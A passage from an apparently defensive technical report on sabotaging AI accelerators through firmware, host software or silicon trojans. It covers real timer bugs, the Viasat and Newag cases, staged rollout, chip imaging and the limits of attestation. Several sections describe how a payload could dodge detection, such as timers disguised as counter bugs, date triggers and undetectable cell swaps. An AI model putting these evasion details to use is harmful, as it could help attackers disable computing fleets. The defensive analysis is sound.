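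A declared off-switch could also make a hidden one somewhat easier to conceal. Every chip would regularly accept outside messages, and the blocks would already be able to halt its logic, so a corrupt designer or supplier would have much less to add. Petrie recommends checking the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. Anyone buying accelerators with a declared off-switch should ask for the results of both checks, preferably from a laboratory that neither the vendor nor the authoriser controls.

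## Judging the firmware route and comparing it with silicon

An attacker who can sign firmware and get operators to install it doesn't need to change the silicon. A small amount of code could stop an accelerator or slow it down. Firmware also avoids several difficulties of a hardware trojan. It can store a count that survives a power cut, it may be able to read the date from the host server, and the attacker can test it on the real product beforehand. Ordinary bugs have already produced some of the effects an attacker would want, including GPUs that hang after about 60 days.

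### What firmware controls

Small processors inside a modern GPU manage its memory, links to other chips, power and security. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), based on a talk by an Nvidia vice-president, puts their number at 10 to 40 per chip. One of them, the GPU System Processor (GSP), turns general commands from the host server's driver into settings for individual circuits. The GSP has full access to the GPU, so code running on it can reach the whole chip, unlike a trojan in a single core.

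Other firmware runs the server around the GPUs. A baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that works even when the main processors are off, manages the fans and power. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1*, which covers a server with eight GPUs, lists separate firmware for power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, switch chips from Broadcom, signal repeaters from Astera Labs, network cards from Intel, and drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. A fault in one of these parts can stop a training job even if every GPU is healthy. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs in which a firmware bug caused a growing number of drives to stop accepting new data. Meta's software found the affected servers and removed them.

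The release notes for Nvidia's B300 servers show how much a wrong setting can do. They list bugs that made fan speeds drop unexpectedly and temperature limits that shut systems down unnecessarily. A wrong default power profile in the chips that connect the GPUs slowed the step in which the GPUs combine their results. In rare cases, systems had more memory and data errors than expected until an update changed their power settings. An attacker could cause any of these problems on purpose. Firmware that kept the voltage or temperature too high would also make chips wear out sooner, without the altered multipliers that Heidary and Joardar simulated.

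Firmware also helps repair memory by replacing failing rows with spare ones when the GPU restarts. Some other settings can change without a new firmware version. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes stored options for memory error correction and for the links between GPUs. The GPU applies these options each time it starts, and an operator who checked only version numbers would miss a change to them.

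### Who signs it and how it reaches a fleet

On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, start-up begins with code built permanently into the chip. This code starts a security processor, which checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. That piece checks and starts the GSP's firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, notes that Nvidia signs this firmware and keeps its source code private. The researchers had to infer what the GPU's controllers do from patents and the controllers' exchanges with the driver.

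A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the firmware, not that the firmware is harmless. The person behind a harmful update could be an employee, a company following a government order, or an intruder in the signing system. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, and criminals soon used two of the company's stolen, expired certificates for Windows software to sign malware. This is only a partial precedent, because these were not the keys for GPU firmware, which Nvidia presumably guards more closely.

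A stolen firmware key would be more dangerous than a stolen licence key in Petrie's proposed off-switch, because the firmware key could also stop chips.

One of the two main ways firmware reaches a fleet is with the driver. The GSP's firmware arrives this way, and GPUs that support it use it by default, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*. The driver loads the firmware into the GPU during start-up, so an administrator who installs a new driver also changes the firmware, perhaps without thinking of it as a firmware update.

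The rest mostly sits in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and includes the vBIOS, the firmware that a GPU uses to start. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* explains that administrators can rewrite the flash from the server's operating system or through the BMC. They can list several servers in one file and update them together, then cut the power to activate the new version. The GPU part of the update takes about ten and a half minutes per server. A fleet of 20,000 GPUs has 2,500 such servers, so updating them one by one would take 18 days, while updating a hundred at a time would take under five hours.

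Nvidia's *Known Issues* for the B200 states that operators have to download these flash updates from a support website. This gives them time to test an update or refuse it. But they can't choose individual fixes for the GPU, because the tool rewrites the firmware of the whole GPU tray at once.

Operators may be unable to go back to an older firmware version. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that customers using its Secure AI features cannot return from version 1.8.0 of the Hopper firmware to 1.7.1 or earlier. Vendors often block old versions because they may contain known security holes, and some chips enforce the block with fuses that cannot be reset. If a harmful update came with such a block, the operator would have to wait for the vendor to sign a clean replacement, which the vendor might refuse to do if it was the attacker.

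### Timers that nobody intended

Mistakes have caused several shipped products to fail after a fixed time. In November 2019, a supplier told HPE that some of its solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours in use, or about three years and nine months. In February 2020, a supplier reported a similar fault at 40,000 hours in models used across the industry. HPE released new firmware for both, but its guide does not give the number of drives affected.

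StorageReview's *HPE Announces Critical Firmware Update for Specific SAS SSDs* reported that neither a drive nor its data could be recovered after the first of these faults, and that drives put into service at the same time would probably fail at the same time. This defeats the usual precaution of keeping copies on several drives, because the drives in a new server normally go into service together.

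The number 32,768 is 2<sup>15</sup>, one more than the largest value a signed 16-bit counter can hold, so the first fault was probably a counter overflow. Overflow of that kind doesn't explain the fault at 40,000 hours. Both counts covered the drive's total hours in use, so restarting the drive did not reset them. Drive firmware already has the permanent memory needed to keep such a count.

AMD's EPYC 7002 server processors have a timer fault that a restart does clear. AMD (2023) warned that a core may fail to wake from a sleep state and hang about 1,044 days after the last reset. AMD planned no fix and advised customers to restart before then or turn off the sleep state. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page lists 25 affected processor models. One, the 7742, is the host processor in Nvidia's DGX A100 servers, so the fault could have stopped AI work even though it isn't in the GPU.

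AMD did not explain the number but said the exact time depends on the processor's reference clock. A counter running at 100 megahertz, the usual speed of that clock, would reach 2<sup>53</sup> after 1,042.5 days. That is close enough to suggest another counter overflowing. If so, the bug is an accidental version of the countdown trojan described earlier, and AMD's tests missed it.

More recently, a bug could cause Nvidia's current B200 and B300 AI GPUs to hang after about 60 days or more of continuous running. Nvidia traced it to vBIOS code that manages the links between GPUs. The bug involved a counter that adds up the time this code spends handling messages. Nvidia fixed it for the B200 in release 26.03.1, apparently from March 2026. Google Cloud's *Known issues* recommends resetting the GPUs at least every 60 days and, if work stops, checking whether the machine has been up for more than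 65 days.

If an operator had switched on a new cluster of these GPUs in one day and left it running, many of them could have hung within a short time of each other. The day would have varied between GPUs, because the counter depended on how much work the links did. Neither company says how many GPUs were affected. Restarting servers every few weeks, the precaution suggested earlier against hidden countdowns, would also have prevented this fault.

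These bugs show that a timer can pass a vendor's tests and reach customers. They are weaker evidence that a deliberate timer could, because colleagues reviewing the code might ask what it is for. But an attacker could make the timer look like a mistake, such as a counter that is slightly too small. That error is common, and it would be hard to prove later that someone had chosen the size on purpose.

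### Throttling one kind of work

Nvidia has deliberately slowed a single kind of work on its own products. In early 2021, gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, partly because people were using them to earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by mining, which means repeating one calculation, a hash, as fast as possible. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 card would recognise Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about 50 per cent.

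The limiter depended on more than the driver. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes an Nvidia spokesman saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing it. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported that the test driver that mistakenly removed the limit in March contained code meant for internal use. A later driver restored the limit.

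Outsiders also found ways around it. The mining company NiceHash released software that recovered all the lost speed on cards with the second version of the limiter and 90 per cent on those with the third, according to TechPowerUp. In late 2022, after Ethereum stopped using mining, Nvidia reportedly dropped the limiter in a new driver without mentioning it in the release notes. TechPowerUp based this report on one RTX 3080 Ti owner, who found that the card's mining speed had doubled.

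The limiter is the closest real precedent for a degradation payload aimed at one workload. It halved mining speed on a mass-market product and was meant to leave games unaffected. However, Nvidia announced the limit, so it did not have to escape notice. Miners' income depended on their speed, so they measured it constantly and had a strong reason to defeat the limiter. An AI operator would also quickly notice a 50 per cent slowdown, but might miss one of 3 per cent.

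### Switching off modems and trains

The best-documented attack that disabled many devices at once hit home satellite modems on the KA-SAT network of Viasat, an American company. It happened on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruders got in through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the network that managed the modems. They then sent commands to many modems simultaneously, overwriting important data in their flash memory.

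Tens of thousands of modems went offline and did not reconnect. Large numbers disappeared across Europe in about 45 minutes. A factory reset could restore them, but Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 new ones because replacing them was often quicker. Reversemode's *Viasat incident* (2022) independently compared flash memory from an attacked modem and a working one, and found a destructive pattern in the attacked modem's memory. BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency* reports that Britain, the European Union and the United States blamed Russia.

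Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had used its firmware update system. They apparently needed neither a signing key nor a hidden flaw in the modems, because they controlled the network that the modems already accepted commands from. A GPU fleet has a similar weak point in the network that connects its BMCs. An intruder there could turn off thousands of servers without installing anything. Recovery would probably be faster than it was for Viasat, since the servers are in a few buildings with engineers nearby, but the operator would first have to lock the intruder out.

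A dispute in Poland involves alleged locks in a product's own software. In 2022, several trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after an independent workshop serviced them for a regional railway. The workshop hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who copied the software from the trains' control computers and studied it.

In December 2023, the researchers reported that the software could disable a train that had stood still for too long or had spent time at the GPS position of a competitor's workshop. They found a date check that produced a false compressor fault in one train, and locks in most of the roughly 30 trains they examined. Newag denied adding any locks, suggested that someone else had interfered with the software, and sued the researchers. The researchers' account of what the code did is much stronger evidence than any published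 about the H20, but it doesn't prove who wrote the code.

The case also shows that a small team can find a hidden lock in firmware. But the railway's trains had already stopped working, so the researchers knew where to look and someone had a reason to pay them. GPU firmware is harder to inspect because there is a lot of it and it changes often, though reading it is still much easier than searching 80 billion transistors under a microscope.

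### Silicon, firmware and host software compared

The Viasat attack is a reason to add a third route, host software, to the comparison. Host software runs on a server's main processors and includes the operating system, the GPU driver and the scheduler that assigns jobs. In the table, this route also includes control of the management network. Nobody has published reliable costs for such attacks on AI fleets, so the entries on cost, lead time and discovery are estimates.

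| | Silicon trojan | Firmware payload | Host software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | Chip designer, supplier of a circuit block, or foundry with inside help | Someone who controls the signing key or can slip code into a signed release | Anyone who gains administrator access |
| Cost and lead time | Probably millions of dollars and two years or more | Cheap for an insider, expensive for an intruder; weeks to months | Usually the cheapest; days to months |
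| Choice of targets | Usually every chip of one model | One model, one customer or even one chip | Whichever operator the attacker has broken into |
| Trigger | A count, or a signal that has to reach the right circuit | A date, hours in use, a type of work or a command | A direct command or a date |
| Reversibility | Attacker cannot withdraw it; operator has to replace the chip | Attacker can remove it with an update; operator can too, if a clean version exists | Operator can reinstall the software once the intruder is out |
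| Traces left | The circuit stays in every chip | Signed copies remain in customers' archives | Logs and files, which the attacker may delete |
| Survival of a reflash (rewriting the firmware) | Yes | No, unless the new version contains it too | Yes, because a reflash does not touch the server's disks |
| Chance of discovery before use | Low, but it lasts for the life of the chip | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

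Malicious firmware can target specific GPUs because every Nvidia GPU has a unique built-in identity key, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes. A vendor could also give one customer a different firmware file from everyone else, but this is riskier because two customers who compared their copies would see the difference.

### Which route an attacker would choose

An attacker who wants to stop one company's fleet for a few days would almost certainly use host software. This method requires no help from the chip's vendor, works on whatever chips the company has, and lets the attacker first find out what would cause the most disruption. But the attacker has to get in and stay hidden until the chosen moment, which may be difficult against a large AI company with a good security team.

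Firmware is more attractive than a silicon trojan to an attacker who wants to reach many operators at once or slow their work for months. A government with power over the vendor would be especially well placed to use it, because it could wait until a crisis, order a payload for a particular country's chips, and cancel the order if the crisis passed. With a silicon trojan, it would have to decide several years earlier.

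A payload in silicon would be more useful if the target had stopped accepting updates. A Chinese company that distrusts Nvidia, or a military operator on an isolated network, might keep its H20s on the firmware they came with. Even then, the attacker could put the payload in the factory firmware. The operator could not replace that with firmware of its own, because the chip runs only what the vendor has signed. A silicon payload's ability to survive a reflash therefore matters mainly if the operator can get a clean signed version of the firmware, or can study it closely enough to find the payload.

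A foundry or a supplier of circuit blocks has no access to the signing key, so it may also prefer silicon. It would still face the timing and delivery problems that make a hidden kill switch unreliable. A flaw that let the chip accept unsigned firmware might suit it better than a complete kill switch. Yang and colleagues and Dorschel and colleagues built broadly similar trojans. An attacker with such a flaw could choose the payload later, but would still have to get it onto the machines.

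The last case is a government preparing for a war in which it expects to lose all contact with the target's computers. A timer or a signal hidden in silicon might be the only option left. But the government would be relying on a mechanism it had never rehearsed, and the enemy might have replaced the chips by then. For nearly every other purpose, firmware or host software looks cheaper and easier to control.

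### Staged rollout

Operators can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few servers first. Suppose that the operator of 20,000 GPUs puts new firmware on 200 of them, waits two weeks, adds 2,000 more, waits another two weeks, and then updates the other 17,800 over a further two weeks. The whole process takes six weeks. The table shows how much warning the operator would get if a payload stopped every GPU that had the new firmware:

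| When the payload fires | GPUs lost at first | Time to protect the others |
|---|---|---|
| On installation | 200 | The others never get the update |
| 20 days after installation | 200 | 14 days for the next 2,000; the rest never get the update |
| 60 days after installation | 200 | 14 days for the next 2,000, at least 28 days for the rest |
| On a date after the rollout has finished | 20,000 | None |

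Staging helps even when the delay before failure is longer than the rollout, because the GPUs that got the update first also fail first. It would have given a similar warning of the B200 fault, as long as the operator had not reset the first GPUs in the meantime. The warning is useful only if the operator can go back to the old version or install a fixed one, so it makes sense to test whether the update can be undone on the first 200 GPUs before installing it on the other 19,800.

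Drivers need the same treatment, since they carry the GSP's firmware. This is harder because all the servers in a training job normally run the same driver version. The operator may have to start with small jobs that run entirely on the new driver.

A payload triggered by a calendar date or a command defeats staging because it can fire on every machine at once. An attacker who knew that large operators take about six weeks to stage an update could choose a date six months away. To look for a date-triggered payload, the operator can set the clocks on a few isolated servers months ahead and run normal work on them. This should trigger a simple date check, but code that also checked for signs of a real fleet, such as links to thousands of other GPUs, would stay dormant. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests in a similar way for years before US regulators exposed it in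 2015.

Keeping a tenth of the fleet on the previous version, as a holdout group, would leave 2,000 GPUs running after the payload's date. Those GPUs would miss security fixes and keep old bugs, so the operator would have to update them eventually. If it did so before the payload's date, they would fail with the others. A payload already planted in the previous version would stop all 20,000 GPUs.

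## Inspecting chips and firmware before installation

A buyer can have an accelerator tested, measured and imaged before installing it, but no published method could show that a current AI chip is free of a hidden kill switch. Cheap checks catch defective chips and crude tampering, while expensive ones can find factory alterations in older chips and perhaps in small parts of newer chips. Firmware is much easier to check than circuitry, but the buyer has to rely on the vendor to say what the correct firmware is.

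### Functional tests

A functional test gives a chip known inputs and compares its outputs with the right answers. For accelerators, an operator might run ordinary training and text generation on each new server for a week and check the results against those from a server that already works. Most operators run new servers for a while anyway, so the test takes little extra effort. It finds weak chips, wrong settings and any trojan that is always on and visibly changes the results.

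Functional testing is poor at finding dormant logic because the test inputs would have to match the trigger, as Ashok, Turner and colleagues explain in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022). Testing more chips helps only against fairly short triggers. A week of random data on 20,000 chips would probably hit a 64-bit trigger but almost certainly miss an 80-bit one.

Many chips can also test their own circuits and report the result, but a trojan could interfere with the test too. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), by the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang, describes a trojan whose extra circuitry supplies the correct answers during a self-test.

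### Power, magnetic fields and timing

A trojan's trigger circuit monitors for its activation signal even while the trojan is dormant, so it uses a little power and slightly delays signals on the wires it is connected to. Side-channel tests measure a chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or signal delays and compare them with those of a reference chip known to be clean. These tests can reveal a trojan that has not been activated, but only if its effect is large enough to measure.

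Ashok and colleagues tried an unusually sensitive version that uses a thin diamond placed on the chip. Defects in the diamond glow differently depending on the magnetic field, so a camera can map the chip's currents in a square about 4 millimetres across. The team put trojans into a programmable chip to stand in for one altered by a foundry. Software then sorted the images into groups without labels showing which came from altered circuits. The method could detect triggers as small as 0.5 per cent of the logic.

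That is still far too coarse for an accelerator. A square of Nvidia's H100 measuring 4 millimetres on each side would hold roughly 1.6 billion transistors. If the same limit applied to each square, a trigger with fewer than about 8 million transistors would go undetected. One of Petrie's security blocks needs only 40,000. Measuring the whole chip's power would be even less useful, because the A2 trigger used at most half a microwatt, less than a billionth of the 700 watts that an H100 can draw.

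The buyer also needs a clean chip for comparison. If the foundry altered the masks, no such chip exists. The sorting method that Ashok and colleagues used does not need a chip known to be clean, but *Trojan Awakener* (Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik, 2021) points out that methods of this type need some clean chips in the sample. A laboratory could measure a few chips, take them apart and inspect them under a microscope, and use their measurements as the reference if it found nothing wrong. This works only if the microscope inspection is reliable.

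Timing tests are also limited because a buyer without the vendor's test equipment can usually measure how fast the whole chip runs, but not how long a signal takes to travel along a particular wire.

### Laser imaging of dormant logic

Krachenfels and colleagues found a way to see dormant circuits without triggering them. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a laser can reach the transistors through the back of the chip. The team stopped the chip's clock and made its supply voltage rise and fall slightly at a steady rate, which made the reflected light vary at the same rate. The size of this variation depended on whether each transistor was on or off. Scanning the laser across the chip therefore mapped its logic, including the dormant parts.

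The method compares a map of the chip with one taken when the design was known to be clean. In tests on programmable chips made in 28- and 20-nanometre processes, it could reveal changes as small as a single logic gate. It did not damage the chips, so a buyer could in principle use it on chips before putting them into service.

The method suits programmable chips better than accelerators. The owner of a programmable chip loads the design and can record a clean map before sending the chip out, but a GPU buyer gets a finished circuit with no clean map to compare it against. The buyer would also need the vendor's help to stop the clock at exactly the same cycle each time. Krachenfels and colleagues discuss using the method on chips with fixed circuits but did not test one.

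Infrared light also blurs neighbouring transistors together in the densest chips, and some of the newest processes put power wiring on the back of the chip, where it blocks the laser. In *Electron Beam Probing (EBP)*, Asadizanjani (2024) proposes using an electron beam for such chips below 7 nanometres.

Huang's simpler method takes infrared images through the back of a chip already on its circuit board. These show only large features, so they might expose a substituted chip or a large added block, but not a few extra gates. Huang suggests designing chips so that a trojan would have to be big enough to see. For example, the answer to a self-test could depend on a long series of earlier results, all of which a trojan would have to store to fake the answer. Buyers could not add this themselves and would have to ask the accelerator's designer for it.

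### Comparing a chip with its layout

The most direct way to find a factory alteration is to photograph the chip's logic cells and compare each one with the layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this on four chips that Moos had designed for his doctoral research.

The researchers could not add trojans to finished chips, so one group changed the layout files instead. Each genuine chip then differed from its file in ten places, as if a foundry had tampered with it. In four of those places, the chip had a logic cell where the file showed only filler, which occupies unused space. In the other six, the chip and the file had different logic cells. Altogether, the group changed 40 of 3.4 million cells.

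A second group had to find the changes without knowing where they were. It milled away each chip's package, etched off the silicon from the back, and took several thousand images of the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software joined the images and aligned them with the layout. Where the layout showed filler, the software checked for vias, the small vertical connections that a logic cell needs. It compared each remaining cell with a reference image of the same cell type.

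| Process | Cells | Area imaged | Imaging time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The group found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell. The three it missed were all replacements on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, few enough for a person to check. Dust and debris caused some of them. On the smallest chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

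These are good results, and the software can miss a few cells and still catch a trojan. At 28 nanometres, it missed half of the replacements. If a trojan needed ten replacements and each had an even chance of escaping detection, all ten would escape about once in a thousand attempts. But this assumes that the attacker chooses cells at random.

The comparison also has serious limitations for accelerator buyers. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is clean and that any tampering happens during manufacturing or transport. If the chip's designer or a supplier of circuit blocks had put a trojan in the layout, the chip would still match the file. The buyer would also need that file, which vendors guard closely. Without it, a laboratory could compare chips with each other but would miss any change present in all of them.

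Images of the cells also don't show most of the wiring above them, so they probably wouldn't reveal the ageing attack that Heidary and Joardar simulated, which swaps input wires without changing the cells.

### Opposite cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images with a better method. Their software examined 50 copies of each type of cell and recorded where the vias usually were, which removed most of the effect of dust and blur. For each cell on the chip, it then checked whether another type fitted better than the one named in the layout.

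The new method found all 24 replaced cells, compared with 21 for the old one. False alarms among the replacements fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometres and from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nanometres. At 65 nanometres they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misidentified bright blemishes as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together.

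They then looked for the swaps that would be hardest to see. Five pairs of cells at 28 nanometres had identical via patterns but different functions, as did one pair at 90 nanometres and one at 40. Most pairs were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a bit on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it.

A sharper microscope would not solve this, because the patterns match. Images of the lowest wiring layer would also show little or no difference between such opposites. Some microscope techniques can detect doping, the added impurities that determine how a transistor works, and might distinguish some of the pairs. But good doping images of a whole chip would be expensive and difficult to get.

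To show what an attacker could do, the team designed the processor backdoor described earlier, which took three cell swaps in a 65-nanometre version of the processor and two in a 28-nanometre version. Nobody manufactured either design, but the team could judge how the swaps would look because the old dataset had images of nearly all the cells involved. Inspectors using images of that quality would miss the swaps, even with the method that had found all 24 random replacements.

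This is a bigger worry for backdoors than for kill switches. The backdoor is always on, so a program that tried to use forbidden functions would expose it. Dorschel and colleagues expect a version with its own trigger to need many more swaps. An attacker limited to invisible swaps would have to build that trigger from gates the chip already uses without disrupting their normal function, which looks very hard.

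The team also tested a fix on the 28-nanometre design by telling the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. This increased the chip's area by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent, and worsened its timing by 0.047 per cent. A foundry could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like any cell in the layout. Buyers cannot make this change themselves, but they can ask whether the vendor has.

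### From 28 nanometres to current accelerators

In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on working out a circuit from finished hardware. Most of the chip studies that gave a process covered 180 to 28 nanometres. The 28-nanometre generation dates from about 2010, while current AI accelerators use processes sold as 5, 4 or 3 nanometres. Only four studies dealt with FinFETs, the raised transistors that manufacturers introduced around 2012, and none dealt with gate-all-around transistors, which followed around 2022.

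Karadağ and colleagues warn that "current nodes cannot be properly verified". Their review covers only published research, and government laboratories may be well ahead. The published work is also difficult to build on. Of the 30 sets of tools or data researchers had released, only seven let the reviewers reproduce a paper's main results.

Laboratories have started to open up newer chips. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes removing the layers of a 10-nanometre chip one at a time from the back, so that a microscope can photograph each one. The gas that strips the silicon also etches away the FinFETs, leaving the insulation that surrounded them. The paper demonstrates only how to prepare a chip, but a search for trojans would need this step.

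X-rays can produce sharp images without removing layers. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024) shows part of a commercial chip in enough detail to study individual transistors. The sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the researchers had to cut it out of the chip, according to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, and that an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory reduce this to one. Even at that speed, imaging the H100's whole die would take around 4,700 years, because its area of 814 square millimetres is equal to that of about 41 million such samples.

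These X-rays came from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that few buyers could use regularly. Commercial laboratory machines typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, which is too coarse for transistors but good enough to find an extra die in the package or an unexpected part on the circuit board. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) finds that the industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres in its own laboratories.

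Chip size is now a bigger obstacle to inspection than image resolution. *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors* (2026) reports near-atomic detail in prototype transistors, but a buyer would have to check billions of transistors. An H100 has about 850 times the area that Puschner and colleagues imaged on a 28-nanometre chip, so at the same pace their microscope would take three and a half years to image it.

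Smaller transistors would need finer images. If each pixel covered one nanometre and took two microseconds, imaging one layer of an H100 would take about 52 years, or ten months on a 60-beam microscope. A laboratory could save time by imaging only the clock, reset and power controls, but the vendor would have to say where they are. A kill switch would probably have to reach these controls to stop the whole chip.

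### How many chips to destroy

Electron-microscope inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. Ashok and colleagues point out that a foundry could make a second set of masks and put a trojan in only some of the chips. If 1 per cent of the chips contain it, the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all clean is 0.99<sup>n</sup>. This first falls below 5 per cent when n is 299, so the buyer would have to destroy at least 299 chips for a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one.

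| Share of chips with the trojan | Altered chips in a fleet of 20,000 | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20,000 | 1 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 5 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 200 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2,995 |

The last column assumes a very large supply of chips, so the true numbers for this fleet are slightly lower. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 299 accelerators would cost about $9 million. Imaging one layer of each on the 60-beam microscope would take more than 250 years.

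Sampling works better against the attacks that would do the most damage. To remove half of a fleet's computing power, an attacker would have to alter about half the chips, and a random sample of five for destructive inspection would probably include an altered one. A trojan in 1 per cent of the chips could still disrupt many large training jobs, but only until the operator replaced those chips. Altering a small share is more useful to the attacker in Ashok and colleagues' example of bank cards, because each altered card can be worth money by itself.

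If the trojan is in the only set of masks, every chip has it, so an inspector who can recognise the change needs only one chip. The laboratory would still want a few spares, because a mistake while removing layers can ruin a chip.

Recognising the change is the harder condition to meet. If an inspector had a 70 per cent chance of spotting the trojan in each altered chip, the 1 per cent case would require 427 chips instead of 299. But a larger sample would not help if the altered cells looked identical to the original ones, because the inspector would miss the change every time.

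The buyer should also choose the chips at random from different deliveries, since a dishonest vendor would send clean ones.

### Checking firmware by attestation

A buyer can check firmware on every chip without destroying any. In attestation, the chip sends a signed report of its identity and firmware, and someone compares the report with the expected values. NVIDIA offers this through Fleet Intelligence, in the following steps:

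1. The GPU measures its firmware and configuration while it is running. A measurement is usually a hash, a short number calculated from a file, which changes completely if even one bit of the file changes.
2. The GPU signs the measurements using a certificate stored on the chip, which traces back to Nvidia.
3. A program on the server sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
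4. The service compares them with a reference list that Nvidia creates when it builds each version of the vBIOS.
5. The service returns a pass or a fail, which the operator can see in the Fleet Intelligence portal.

The checks run daily or at the operator's request. They cover Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H20. They should catch counterfeit GPUs, firmware altered during shipping, and servers that missed an update.

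Attestation verifies a chip's identity and firmware, but its measurements do not cover the chip's gates. A GPU with a hidden circuit could therefore hold a genuine certificate, load the correct firmware and pass every time. The hidden circuit might even interfere with the circuits that make or sign the measurements, though the attacker would not need it to do this.

Nvidia also supplies the reference values. If an official release contained a harmful payload, the reference values would come from that same build, and every GPU running it would pass attestation. Attestation therefore protects well against an outsider who tampers with firmware, but hardly at all against someone who controls the official release.

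An operator can rely less on the vendor by saving each firmware file and comparing it with other customers' copies. A large buyer could also ask the vendor to let an independent laboratory review the source code and build the firmware from it. If the laboratory's file matches the vendor's, apart from the signature, the buyer knows that the GPUs run the reviewed code.

The GPU's report also leaves out much of the server's other firmware, which needs separate checks. It makes sense to save the GPU measurements when a server arrives and again after each approved update. If the measurements change at any other time, the operator should take the server out of use until it finds the cause, even if Nvidia's service still returns a pass.

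## Measuring how often healthy accelerators fail

An operator can recognise sabotage only by comparing it with ordinary failures, which happen every day in a large fleet. Published rates for AI clusters mostly fall between two and seven failures per 1,000 servers a day. A driver bug or a few bad machines can multiply the rate for weeks, so a sudden rise in failures is not suspicious by itself.

### Early failures, the steady period and wear-out

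Engineers usually divide a product's life into three periods. In the first weeks or months, the failure rate is high because some units have defects that the factory's tests missed, such as a weak solder joint. Once those units have failed, the rate settles at a lower level and the remaining failures are more or less random. Years later, the rate rises again as the chips wear out. Engineers call the graph of this rate the bathtub curve because it is high at both ends and low in the middle.

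Early failures matter to AI companies because they install chips in large batches. Suppose that 1 per cent of new chips have a defect that makes them fail within three months, and that chips without the defect fail at 6 per cent a year. An operator who installs 20,000 chips in one day would expect about 300 ordinary failures in the first quarter and about 200 more from the defect. The failure rate would then fall by two-fifths, without any repairs, because the defective chips would already have failed.

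Chips bought in the same year tend to wear out at around the same time, if the operator keeps them that long. Many old chips failing within a few months would therefore be weak evidence of a planted ageing attack.

### What operators record

Several different events can appear in an operator's records as failures. The mildest is often an error code, such as the numbered XID that Nvidia's driver writes to the server's log when it detects a problem. XID 79 means the server can no longer reach the GPU, while XID 31 indicates a bad memory access, which a bug in a user's program can cause.

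Memory errors have their own counters. A GPU stores check bits alongside its data, which let it correct one wrong bit in a group, or detect two without being able to correct them. An uncorrectable error usually ends the job that was using the memory. Operators also count interruptions, in which a job stops unexpectedly, and swaps, in which an engineer replaces a part.

These counts can differ greatly for the same machines. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 895 days of operation on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In that time, Delta's 448 A100 GPUs logged 14,821 errors of the kinds the paper classes as critical. There were 34 uncorrectable memory errors, and engineers replaced only four GPUs, or about 0.4 per cent a year. More than half of the logged errors were bad memory accesses, which often disappear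 when the program tries again.

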